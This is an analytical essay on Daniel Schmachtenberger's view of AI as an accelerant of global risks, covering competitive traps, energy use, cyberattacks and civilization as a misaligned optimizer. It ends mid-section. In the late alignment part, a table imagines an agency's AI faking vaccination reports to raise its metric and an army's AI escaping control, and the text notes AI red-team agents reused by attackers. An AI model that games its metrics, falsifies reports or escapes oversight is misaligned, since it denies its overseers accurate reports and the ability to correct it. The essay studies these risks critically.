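# Daniel Schmachtenberger on AI as an accelerant of the metacrisis

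## The ideas behind the argument: metacrisis, superorganism and competitive traps

Daniel Schmachtenberger is an independent thinker who works on catastrophic risk and the collapse of civilizations. He is a founding member of The Consilience Project, a publication of the Civilization Research Institute. He argues that the main danger of artificial intelligence is that it serves markets, states and armies, which already do global harm and can use AI to do more of it, faster. He does not claim technical expertise in AI, and describes his subject as how ideas of progress relate to risk.

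Schmachtenberger has made the argument mostly in long recorded conversations. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, released hers on 30 March 2023 as the first episode of her podcast, titled *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism* (2023). Nate Hagens, who left Wall Street to study energy and the economy, released a conversation of more than three hours with him on 17 May 2023 as *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism*. Another, about AI and the environment, followed on 17 July 2024 as *Silicon Dreams and Carbon Nightmares* (2024). Introducing it on his podcast, The Great Simplification (2024), Hagens called Schmachtenberger "directionally correct" but expected energy shortages and other limits to arrive before the worst of what Schmachtenberger predicts.

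### A crisis with shared causes

"Metacrisis" is Schmachtenberger's name for many global risks (nuclear war, ecological collapse, engineered pandemics, runaway AI) together with the causes that he says produce them all. David Lane and Dimitri van der Leeuw had already used the word in roughly this sense in a 2011 paper, according to *Metacrisis*, an overview of the idea's history. They traced the financial, energy and climate crises to the way society organizes innovation. Later writers, including Schmachtenberger's collaborator Zak Stein, located the root in culture, education and the mind. Schmachtenberger puts more weight on incentives, because a company with a wise and careful culture can still lose its market to a reckless one.

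The term "metacrisis" refers to the causes that the risks share as well as the risks themselves. In the May 2023 conversation on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger said that these underlying drivers "overdetermine failure", so that preventing an AI disaster still leaves the engineered pandemic, and saving the fisheries does nothing for the soil. In his view, dealing with the risks individually gains only a tiny bit of time. But governments eventually removed lead from petrol for cars, and health workers eradicated smallpox, without rebuilding the world economy. His claim could still hold if new dangers arise faster than people fix old ones, but he doesn't count the new dangers or the fixes.

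Hagens's related idea of the "superorganism" describes the global economy as one growth-seeking system that nobody steers. People organize themselves into families, firms and nations around profit, he says, and the profits add up to GDP, which takes energy, materials and technology to produce. Society has left decisions about the whole system to the market, whose prices leave out most of the damage. When banks lend, they create the sum lent but not the interest on it, so in Hagens's view the economy also has to grow for borrowers to pay. This last step is weaker than the others, because borrowers can earn back the interest that lenders spend, but the profit motive does not depend on it.

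### Why people who see the harm carry on

Schmachtenberger uses the multipolar trap to explain why competitors who understand the damage keep causing it. In such a trap, each competitor does what harms all, because whoever abstains loses. Scott Alexander popularized the term in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which calls the force behind these traps Moloch, a name taken from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. *Metacrisis* quotes a passage from the essay in which a competitor finds that sacrificing a value outside the contest gives an advantage within it. Those who make the sacrifice prosper and the rest die out. Soon everybody has made it, and the ranking is about the same as before, but everybody is worse off. The process then repeats with another value.

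Schmachtenberger's main economic example is honest pricing. He told Hagens that a firm that paid what it would cost to make its materials renewably and without pollution would price itself out of the market, so "either everybody has to or nobody can". The table uses made-up numbers to show what two firms, A and B, would each earn depending on whether each pays its environmental costs. The earnings include the losses both firms suffer from any environmental damage.

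| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A does not pay** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B pays, A earns 3 by paying and 4 by not paying. If B does not pay, A earns 1 by paying and 2 by not paying. A earns 1 more by refusing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both refuse and earn 2 each, although both would earn 3 if both paid. Neither firm has to be greedy or ignorant for this to happen. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

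The same numbers allow two ways out. One is for a government to fine refusal by more than 1, which makes paying the better choice in both columns. Schmachtenberger reads the Jewish Sabbath this way. Without it, he argues, people who work seven days a week get ahead and force everyone else to follow, and a severe law that binds them all removes the advantage. (He is describing the rule's effect, which is not evidence of why anyone made it.) No such enforcer exists between nations, and he thinks this is why so many of the worst risks are international.

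The other way out needs no enforcer. Suppose the firms meet repeatedly, and each pays as long as the other does but stops for good after a breach. A firm that cheats now gains 1 but loses 1 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, the later losses are worth *d*/(1 − *d*) to it today, which is at least 1 whenever *d* is a half or more. Patient competitors who can watch each other can therefore keep an agreement by themselves. Elinor Ostrom documented how real communities do this, and the philosopher Jonathan Rowson has used her work in responding to Schmachtenberger. Agreements are harder to keep when there are many players, when breaches are easy to hide, or when losing a single round is fatal. Schmachtenberger says hidden breaches are the tricky part of any international agreement, but he does not hold that traps are inescapable.

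### The plough

His best-known illustration of competitive pressure is a thought experiment about the plough, though he tells Hagens that events did not happen exactly this way anywhere. To use a plough, people must domesticate a bull or a buffalo, castrate it, and walk behind it all day with a whip. Some cultures hunt buffalo but believe in the animal's spirit and protect its young. They cannot reconcile that belief with beating one daily, so they reject the plough. Their neighbours adopt it, get a large surplus of calories, raise more children and live through the bad winters. When the groups come into conflict, those who rejected the plough lose. The plough has become what he calls "obligate", meaning that anyone who wants to survive among rivals has to use it or something as powerful.

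The plough story supports a weaker claim than Schmachtenberger sometimes draws from it. Both players in the two-firm table end up poorer, whereas the farmers in this story end up better fed and the losses fall on the hunters, the oxen and a way of seeing animals. The story shows that competition can make a technology compulsory whether or not it is good. Antibiotics, for example, would spread among rival armies in the same way. Showing that a compulsory technology also leaves everybody worse off requires separate evidence in each case.

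Schmachtenberger uses this to argue against simply refusing new technology. A group that opts out because of the long-term harms may be right about them, but it loses wars and markets to groups that opt in, and so loses its say over the future. He calls refusal naive pessimism. He describes his own position as conditional optimism, meaning that new tools could do a great deal of good if something other than the present system built them and set their purposes.

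### Narrow goals as the root

Hagens took the market's compulsion to grow as the underlying cause. Schmachtenberger corrected him, saying that "narrow goal achieving is the underlying generative dynamic" and that growth is its by-product. A goal is narrow if it covers only a few people, a few measures or a short time, and leaves out the effects on everything else.

Anyone with a goal finds that a little surplus helps, because money, land or weapons keep options open. But one party's extra security lowers a rival's, so the rival builds up too, and the first party then needs more than it did at the start. The total use of energy and materials rises as the sum of these separate efforts to stay ahead, even though nobody in the race is trying to enlarge the world economy. Ending capitalism would therefore not be enough, and Schmachtenberger says that communist and feudal societies did the same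 kind of environmental harm. He adds that people were hunting species to extinction and ruining topsoil long before industry.

Narrow goals can also do damage without competition or cruelty. Schmachtenberger imagines a United Nations agency whose task is to end hunger, and whose budget and officials' jobs depend on how many people it feeds. Fertilizer and pesticide raise that number, but they also kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea, and the agency does not count this damage. He attributes this case and the two-firm case in the table to one root cause, but they need different remedies. A fine or a treaty can change what the firms do, while the agency needs someone to notice the damage.

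That breadth is also a weakness. Every goal that a person or an office can write down leaves something out, and Schmachtenberger himself says that no definable set of measures is the right one. But if every human project has incomplete goals, including the successful ones, then incomplete goals cannot by themselves explain why some projects end in disaster. The explanation has to come from the things that vary: how powerful the tool is, how fast it spreads, who can veto it, and whether rivals can make a deal.

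### Has the world been getting better?

An obvious objection to the claim that narrow goals do so much harm is that life has improved enormously while people pursued them. Schmachtenberger and his colleagues answer it in a long essay, The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024). The Great Simplification's *Moving from Naive to Authentic Progress* (2024) lists him as a co-author of the essay. They criticize "the progress narrative", the idea that technology, markets, science and education bring a general improvement in human life.

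The Consilience Project's *Part I* opens with leaded petrol. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, stopped engine knock by adding a lead compound to fuel. Engines ran better, but the compound also spread a nerve poison through the air. *Part I* estimates that humanity lost nearly a billion IQ points as a result, and the last country to ban the fuel for cars did so only in 2021. Harm that falls on people other than those who cause it is called an externality. The essay claims that lead was a typical example, only easier to spot than most.

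The Swedish physician Hans Rosling and the psychologist Steven Pinker helped make famous the opposing case, which rests on long-run data. Life expectancy has risen for two centuries, far fewer children die, literacy has spread, and World Bank charts show a steep fall in extreme poverty. The essay accepts much of this but disputes what it means, with mixed success.

The essay objects that much of the gain in life expectancy comes from fewer deaths in infancy, so adults in earlier times often lived longer than the averages suggest. That is true, but fewer infant deaths are about as clear a gain as the data could show. The essay makes a stronger point when it asks how healthy the added years are, because a life-expectancy chart doesn't measure health.

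The essay says that about as many people live in extreme poverty today as in 1800. That would mean the poverty rate has fallen sharply, because the world's population has grown from roughly one billion to some eight billion. Even if everyone in 1800 was extremely poor, the same number today would be one person in eight. The essay also says that poverty has hardly fallen in thirty years at a threshold of $6.85 a day. If that is a count of people, the share has again fallen, because the population grew by about half in that time. A better objection to the claim that poverty has declined is that dollar measures miss what people once got from common land, foraging and their own fields. Statisticians can put a price on home-grown food, but pricing access to a forest is much harder, which leaves real doubt about the oldest figures.

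Schmachtenberger's deeper reply holds even if the averages are correct. Averages cover only the people someone chose to count, so they leave out extinct species, destroyed cultures and people not yet born. A trend line can also keep rising until the system it depends on fails. He told Hagens on The Great Simplification that the things getting worse are nearing tipping points beyond which the things getting better will not matter, even to the people who benefited from them.

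This reasoning is sound, as another illustrative calculation shows. Suppose civilization runs a 1% risk of ruin every year. Its chance of getting through a century unharmed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance is about 90%. A century of rising averages is therefore about two and a half times as likely in the safer world, but it would not be surprising in the more dangerous one. This makes a good historical record weak evidence against high risk. Since the record is no evidence for high risk either, Schmachtenberger has to support his claims about tipping points independently, from ecology and the study of particular weapons and technologies.

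Data can settle a fair amount of this dispute, including how many children die, what share of people fall below a given poverty line, how much lead is in their blood, and whether a sea has lost its oxygen. With more work, researchers can tie some harms to particular inventions. The essay's longest example, the Haber-Bosch process, shows the limits of data. The process makes fertilizer from nitrogen in the air, and by the essay's figure almost two-fifths of the people now alive would not exist without it. The essay also lists many harms, from heavy metals in soils to obesity and weak jaws, while granting that the causal links vary. Researchers can test each link, but measurement can't determine how many dead zones a billion lives are worth, or whether a vanished species should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that some theorists of progress never define well-being rigorously.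 Both camps here also rely on unstated definitions of it.

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "progress". The Consilience Project holds that a change counts as progress only if it systematically identifies and internalizes its externalities "as far as reasonably possible". Very little in history meets that standard, perhaps not even the smallpox vaccine, and Rosling's charts could not show otherwise.

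## How AI could speed up harms that already exist

Schmachtenberger worries more about AI that does what its users ask than about AI that turns against people. When every company, army and government uses AI for narrow goals, he told Hagens in the 2023 conversation on The Great Simplification, it is "an accelerant" of all the risks within the metacrisis. He takes seriously the possibility that someone might build an autonomous AI that pursues goals different from ours and that nobody can switch off, but he counts this as only one of those risks.

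A fishing company could use AI to find the last dense shoals. These fish would then disappear sooner even though the software followed every instruction, so making it follow instructions more reliably would not help the fish.

This claim, like his optimism about technology, is conditional. It applies to AI as today's institutions use it. If prices, laws and rivalries changed, the same software could have the opposite effect.

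### A tool for every purpose

Schmachtenberger singles out AI because it can be applied so broadly. He says that computing improves bioengineering, drones, nuclear weapons, propaganda, marketing, finance and the chips that run the next AI system, whereas owning a nuclear weapon doesn't make anybody better at bioengineering or building drones. People use intelligence to make all their tools, and AI puts some of that intelligence into a tool. He calls AI "omni use", extending the military planners' term "dual use", which describes technology with both civilian and military applications.

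The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that AI will speed up harm more than repair. A tool that serves any purpose also serves people who repair damage, and Schmachtenberger himself expects AI to help with cancer treatments, batteries and finding leaks in gas pipelines. To conclude that AI will speed up harm more, he also has to show that the present system pays better for harm, which may be true in mining but not in medicine.

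AI also differs from the bomb in that it mostly does physical damage indirectly, through things like laboratories, drills and drones. Those still take money, materials, permits and time, which limits how much AI can speed up these harms and gives governments places to intervene.

### Misuse: when a useful capability becomes cheap

Schmachtenberger argues that AI built for good purposes can also be misused. For example, the methods used to search a chemical database for new medicines can also help someone look for poisons. Because the medical use is valuable, companies improve the system and lower its price, and they cannot easily lower it for doctors alone. He sees a precedent in drones, which governments could keep track of while only armies had them. Once people wanted drones for filming, anyone could buy one.

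He adds that many people who want to do great harm are bad at technology and cannot organize others. "We've been saved by this," he told Hagens. AI can supply some of the missing skill.

How much AI helps someone do harm depends on what else they lack. A would-be poisoner with a good AI chemistry assistant still has to obtain materials, handle them and avoid the police. Hacking happens almost entirely on a computer, so AI's effect should appear there early.

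Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, described how AI was speeding up cyberattacks in a blog post on 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software with which AI agents look for weaknesses and exploit them. Developers had made these programs for red teaming, in which an organization has its own systems attacked to find their flaws. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. This closely resembles the sequence Schmachtenberger described three years earlier.

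According to the agency, the AI agents work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers without such tools, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. But they exploited no new weaknesses and provided no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Consistent with the view of AI as an accelerant, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

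However, the agency told organizations that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said that AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws "faster than ever", and that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. His colleague David Chismon still expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

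I would not read much comfort into the lack of novelty, though.

In September 2026 software makers were already issuing patches at record rates, but officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks, as Martin noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Officials had seen such a rise by late November. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) gave a further warning in December. "Nothing new" describes the autumn's attacks, but later ones could be different. Software is also unusually easy to defend, because a company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day. Nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly, so the good news about hacking doesn't apply well to biology.

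### Efficiency and the Jevons paradox

The other way AI could lead to harm is by increasing resource use. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would raise Britain's consumption of coal, because people would find many more uses for cheaper steam power. When more efficient use of a resource raises its total consumption, the effect is called the Jevons paradox. Hagens and Schmachtenberger expect AI to cause it throughout the economy.

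Whether it happens depends on how strongly people respond to a lower price. Suppose energy is the only cost of some service, such as pumping water, and the price of energy stays the same. If efficiency rises by 25%, each unit of pumping needs a fifth less energy and costs a fifth less. Economists measure the response to the lower price by the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which demand grows when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is constant, demand for pumping varies as efficiency^*e*. Dividing by efficiency gives the energy needed to supply it:

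energy use varies as efficiency^(*e* − 1)

The table gives the results of a 25% gain in efficiency.

| Elasticity *e* | Use of the service | Use of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 12% | down 11% |
| 1 | up 25% | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 40% | up 12% |

When *e* is between 0 and 1, extra demand cancels part of the saving, which economists call a rebound. Above 1, it cancels more than all of the saving. Hagens calls this a backfire, and the term "Jevons paradox" applies only to this case.

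Backfire is less likely when energy is a small part of a service's cost. If energy makes up a quarter of the price, a 1% gain in efficiency lowers the price by only about a quarter of 1%, and *e* has to exceed 4 before total energy use rises. But the formula covers only one service. People may spend their savings on flights, and cheap power may make new industries possible. Schmachtenberger puts most weight on these indirect effects, which are also the hardest to measure.

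Hagens supports the paradox by citing a 36% improvement in energy efficiency since 1990 and a 63% rise in energy use. These figures don't show that the efficiency gains caused the rise, because the world's population also grew and people became richer for many reasons. If his efficiency figure means output per unit of energy, output grew to about 2.2 times its 1990 level (1.36 × 1.63). Producing that much at 1990 efficiency would have raised energy use by about 122%, so one could just as well use his figures to argue that efficiency prevented about half of that increase.

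Hagens could reply that output would have grown less without the efficiency gains. He may be right, but showing this requires an estimate of how much it would have grown without them. For efficiency alone to have caused the whole rise, *e* in the formula above would have to be about 2.6. Schmachtenberger makes a similar leap in the 2024 conversation when he argues that climate efforts have "not even slowed" fossil fuel use, because it rises almost every year. It might have risen more without wind and solar power.

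Schmachtenberger's better example is a mine. A company leaves a deposit in the ground because extraction costs slightly more than the metal will sell for. Then AI interprets seismic and radar data, the company spends less on exploration, the deposit becomes profitable, and a mine replaces an ecosystem. Schmachtenberger calls this a Jevons paradox, but it can be simpler and worse. Cheaper exploration may not reduce the energy used per tonne of metal, so there may be no saving to offset the energy that the extra tonnes require.

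But if buyers want hardly any more copper at a lower price, the new mine mostly replaces an older, costlier one. A company might also leave the deposit alone if the law made it pay for the lost ecosystem.

### What oil companies do with AI

In the 2024 conversation on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger applied the same reasoning to oil, saying that 92% of oil companies are "in major contracts with AI companies" to develop extraction. The number appears to come from the accounting and consulting firm EY. EY's *Applying AI in oil and gas* cites a survey in which more than 92% of oil and gas companies were either investing in AI or planning to do so within two years. That figure would include companies that only planned to invest, and uses of AI unrelated to extraction, such as scheduling truck repairs. Only half of the executives surveyed had begun using AI to solve problems at their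 companies.

The survey may also be old. *Oil and Gas Digital Investment Set to Surge* (Lakshmi, 2019) described an EY poll of 100 oil and gas executives, 42% of whom invested in digital technology mainly for efficiency. The news site Edmonton's Business reported the same 42% from an EY survey and added that 52% were then investing in AI and machine learning. If the 92% comes from that poll, much of it reflected plans to invest, and it was more than five years old when Schmachtenberger used it.

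More recent evidence shows that large firms are far ahead of small ones in using AI. In the second quarter of 2024, just before the conversation, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas surveyed producers in Texas, New Mexico and Louisiana. Of the small producers, 57% neither used AI nor planned to, according to Energy Today's *Oil and gas majors surge ahead in AI usage*. Saudi Aramco, by contrast, put the value it gained from AI in 2025 at $2.6 billion.

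Schmachtenberger is right about the direction, even though the number is wrong. OPEC, the oil producers' group, reported in 2025 that AI had given companies the confidence to explore more difficult reservoirs, according to Energy Digital's *Energy Firms Embrace AI for Exploration Efficiency*. In one Kuwaiti field, the first well drilled with AI may open up reserves equal to three years of the country's production. According to the same article, AI has also helped Kuwait burn off less waste gas, an example of AI speeding up both harm and repair in one company.

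Hagens compares AI in oil extraction to a wider straw in a milkshake, which empties the glass faster without adding much to drink. Schmachtenberger replies that better sensors also help companies find new oil, in the Arctic for instance. Faster pumping mainly brings emissions forward, but new oil adds to the total carbon that people can burn. How much more they burn still depends on the price, producers' quotas and what drivers can buy instead.

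### AI's own electricity, and the emissions it might save

Schmachtenberger sorts AI's environmental effects into three categories, from narrowest to broadest: the energy and materials AI itself uses, its use in extractive and polluting industries, and the general economic growth it brings. He thinks public debate dwells on the narrowest. He says he is not an expert on the detailed energy figures and invites corrections.

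The direct environmental effects of data centres are the easiest to measure. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3% of world demand, according to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In its latest annual outlook, from November 2026, the agency projects that their carbon dioxide emissions will rise by 70% by 2030, as Kitson reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). Since electricity use roughly doubles, the agency evidently expects the supply to become cleaner, but not nearly fast enough to offset the growth.

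AI's electricity use resembles the pattern Jevons described for coal. The energy needed for each AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, Enlit reported from the IEA's findings, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the kinds of tasks had stayed the same, people would have run about fifteen times as many, which corresponds to an *e* of about 1.2 in the formula. But the tasks changed. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* points to more users and to energy-hungry uses such as AI agents, and some of that growth would have happened without any fall in cost. The figures are therefore consistent with a backfire, but they do not establish that efficiency gains caused the rise in electricity use.

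But AI could also help avoid emissions. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions in 2035 by the equivalent of about 5% of energy-related emissions. *Green and intelligent* (2025), by Nicholas Stern and co-authors, estimated a larger potential cut of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035 through changes in electricity, food and road transport, more than data centres would add.

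A rough check supports that comparison. Coal power emits about a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If coal supplied all 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, data centres would emit about 0.95 billion tonnes, less than a third of Stern's lower figure. The two figures are for different years, but the gap is probably too wide for that to change the result.

The savings may not happen. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that policies to promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of the world's energy demand, and rules that open up electricity data cover only 10% of electricity consumption. Meanwhile, companies that expect a return are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. Comparing the possible savings with data centres alone also leaves out Schmachtenberger's two larger circles, including the extra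 oil.

Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford make that criticism more generally in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025). They argue that the debate over AI and the climate focuses on direct effects, such as electricity and water use, and neglects what people do with the efficiency they gain. In their view, business incentives, government and social habits determine whether better technology reduces harm. This is Schmachtenberger's point in more careful language. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford call for studying these effects but do not calculate a total, so their paper cannot settle whether AI's savings or its side effects are larger.

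Policy can change the answer. Schmachtenberger suggests a rule that for every new megawatt of renewable power, a megawatt of fossil power must close permanently. Hagens doubts it would work unless people also agreed to use less energy. A tax is a milder option. In the pumping example, if a tax raises the price of energy by 25% just as efficiency improves by 25%, pumping costs the same as before. People then pump the same amount, and energy use falls by 20% whatever the value of *e*. Such a tax does nothing about hackers, because they can run cheap models on other people's computers.

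## Civilization as a misaligned optimizer, compared with technical AI alignment

The accelerant claim treats AI as a tool that companies and states use. Schmachtenberger also makes a bolder claim about the companies and states themselves: together they already form a superintelligence with the wrong goals. AI researchers call a system superintelligent if it is far more capable than any person, and misaligned if its goals differ from what people want of it. He applies both words to civilization. His argument in the 2023 conversation on The Great Simplification goes roughly like this:

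1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Slime moulds and termite colonies have some of it, and a general intelligence can pursue almost any goal.
2. Markets, companies and states combine the intelligence of many people. The market pays some people to search for new ways of making money and others to exploit whatever the searchers find.
3. The goals of these institutions, such as profit, votes or military advantage, are narrow.
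4. Anyone who pursues a narrow goal with enough power damages what the goal leaves out, and every list of measures leaves something out.
5. So a misaligned superintelligence already exists. It runs on people instead of computer chips, though it uses the chips as well.

Step 2 follows easily from step 1, since if termite colonies are intelligent, then so is a stock exchange. Neither is alarming. The argument depends mostly on the word "super" and on the damage in step 4. Schmachtenberger was also less sure than step 5 suggests. He called the system "a general autonomous super intelligence", but a few minutes later he told Hagens that they had not finished answering whether the market is one.

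Schmachtenberger uses instrumental convergence, an idea from AI safety, to explain what goal a civilization could have when its billions of people want different things. More energy, computers and money would help an AI system achieve almost any final goal, whether curing cancer or making paperclips, so systems with very different final goals are likely to seek the same resources. He says capitalism works the same way. A hospital, a drug cartel and a church all want more money, so the whole system looks like a machine for accumulating capital.

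The parallel is good but limited, because people usually want money in order to spend it, and many stop working once they have enough. Companies are closer to the AI case, since those that reinvest their profits tend to outgrow those that don't.

### Why an incomplete list of measures can be dangerous

To support step 4, Schmachtenberger imagines a very powerful AI that maximizes GDP. War and addiction can raise GDP, so the people in charge add a measure of inequality, then one for carbon, and so on. He says that however many measures they add, the AI can still improve them by damaging something they don't measure.

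Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this, and their proof shows what it depends on. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the features, and the robot raises that goal as far as it can. Whichever features the goal mentions, and however the robot works, it eventually pushes the person's well-being down to any level one cares to name, provided that two conditions hold:

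- For every level of well-being, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one. Loosely, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction ends up somewhere impossible or somewhere worse.
- At least one feature missing from the goal can fall far enough for the loss to outweigh everything the robot gains.

The guarantee fails without compactness, because a robot could pursue an incomplete goal to the limit and still keep returning the person to a fixed level of well-being.

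Suppose there are 10 units of resources to divide between *x* and *y*, and the true value of a division is √*x* + √*y*. An even split is best, with a value of √5 + √5, or about 4.47. Maximizing *x* alone gives √10, or about 3.16. If the division starts at 1 unit for *x* and 9 for *y*, the value is 4. As an optimizer moves resources to *x*, the value rises to 4.47, then falls to 3.16, so maximizing *x* seems to work for nearly half of the way.

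Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the goal. Using any other pair as the goal also left the designers worse off than at the start.

The square-root formula understates the worst case, since the value is still 3.16 with no *y* at all. Growth can also make up for the loss, because maximizing *x* alone with 20 units gives 4.47, as much as the best split of 10. But suppose people can't live without *y*, and the true value is ln *x* + ln *y*. An even split of 10 units then gives 3.22. With only 0.0001 units left for *y*, the value is about −6.9, and it falls without limit as *y* approaches zero. Spending a hundred times the resources, with all the extra going to *x*, adds only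 4.6. Arguments about whether economic growth compensates for environmental damage are partly about which formula fits a given loss. The square root may fit the loss of a beach better, and the logarithm the loss of fertile soil.

The same paper also shows two ways an incomplete goal can be safe. If the robot leaves every unmentioned feature as it was, any gain on the goal is a real gain. This is hard because nobody has a full list of what the goal leaves out. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the goal. This works if the robot wastes nothing, doesn't change the world faster than the person can react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions, and if the goal always covers the features that matter most at the time.

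Schmachtenberger uses "wisdom" for the capacity to see the gap between what scores best on the measures and what one should do. In this model, a person needs only enough wisdom to revise the goal in time, not enough to see the whole. Voters, courts and journalists already do some of this, though often slowly. Governments took a century to get lead out of petrol for cars. AI that speeds up harm without speeding up the revisions makes the bad case more likely. That is a better argument for his worry than the fact that every list is incomplete.

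### Is civilization an optimizer at all?

Others had compared AI with capitalism before Schmachtenberger did. Elon Musk had warned of an AI that picks strawberries and covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields to pick more of them. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) replied that technologists find this plausible because their own companies behave that way. The imaginary AI lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's behaviour makes sense. Chiang wrote that the people who run corporations have insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He concluded that the fear of AI reflects the habits of the technologists who hold it, and not necessarily a real threat.

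Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted Chiang's comparison between companies and superintelligent AI but denied that it makes the danger from AI less real. He wrote that everybody who works at Facebook knows people enjoy offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on it. A superintelligent AI could likewise know what people value and not care. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he argued, but that doesn't show nobody will build one. If anything, the comparison weakens Chiang's case, because companies that ignore human values are a reason to expect the same of other non-human optimizers. Schmachtenberger avoids this mistake because he thinks the dangers from companies and from AI are both real.

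Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, argued against the comparison itself in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. He argues that companies outperform individuals only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010 would have done little better than its best player. He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing aircraft. A company also can't think faster than its staff or redesign their brains, and its staff have their own interests. For example, an executive who had a rival company's boss murdered would risk prison, while most of the profit would go to other people.

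In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and improves with more minds or better organization, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* concludes that corporations come closest to this kind, but ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity. Bostrom's definition also excludes present-day civilization, because a collective superintelligence must far outperform every existing cognitive system, including civilization itself.

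Schmachtenberger could reply that he means civilization as a whole. That helps him on one point, because there is nobody outside civilization to restrain it in the way that, as Yudkowsky notes, governments, rivals and public opinion restrain a company.

A multipolar trap, or Moloch, comes from too little coordination, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would be very well coordinated in pursuit of the wrong target. Schmachtenberger treats them as nearly the same thing, but merging two misaligned AI systems would only make a stronger misaligned system, while merging the firms in the earlier two-firm example would end the trap. Separately, both firms refuse to pay their environmental costs and earn 4 between them, when they could have earned 6, so they fail to achieve even their narrow goal of profit. A single profit-maximizer that owned both would have paid those costs.

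One way to test whether a system is an optimizer is to block its path and see whether it reaches the same result another way. Parts of the economy pass this test. If one mining company gives up a profitable deposit, another usually takes it. The economy as a whole does less well. Millions of willing workers sat idle for much of the 1930s, which no competent maximizer of output would have allowed. Civilization looks more like many small optimizers, of which the successful ones grow, than a single large one.

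The analogy still holds for incomplete goals and for the pressure on anyone who tries to correct them. Tobacco companies resisted correction for decades without needing a single mind to direct them. But the market is unlikely to hide a plan or act faster than people can respond. This difference matters because it gives people time to revise the goals.

### Two questions about any AI system

Technical alignment researchers mostly ask whether an AI system follows its builder's goals, while Schmachtenberger asks whether those goals are broad enough to be worth following. The table gives a hypothetical example for each combination of answers to these two questions.

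| | The AI follows the builder's goals | The AI pursues something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The builder's goals are wide** | A health agency's AI plans vaccinations and looks for side effects | The agency's AI learns to raise the reported number of vaccinations and fakes the reports |
| **The builder's goals are narrow** | A fishing company's AI finds the last dense shoals | An army's AI, meant to win a war, escapes the army's control |

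Which question matters more depends on how powerful the AI is. If nobody could switch it off, an AI that pursued goals its builders didn't intend would be a disaster whoever built it, so good motives would help little until somebody solved the technical problem. As long as people can correct the AI, the builders' goals probably matter more.

The division is slightly less clean than it looks in the table. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, call an AI misaligned whenever its reward function differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans". If the people in fishing villages are relevant, the obedient fishing AI is misaligned by this definition too. They compare AI designers to people drafting a contract, who also can't write down everything they intend.

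Schmachtenberger shares Yudkowsky's fear of an AI that escapes control. He told Hagens that if such an AI's goals were as narrow as ours, people might end up like animals in factory farms. He refers listeners to Yudkowsky for the technical case, although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky that a way forward exists.

### Does a builder's narrow goal have to pass into the AI?

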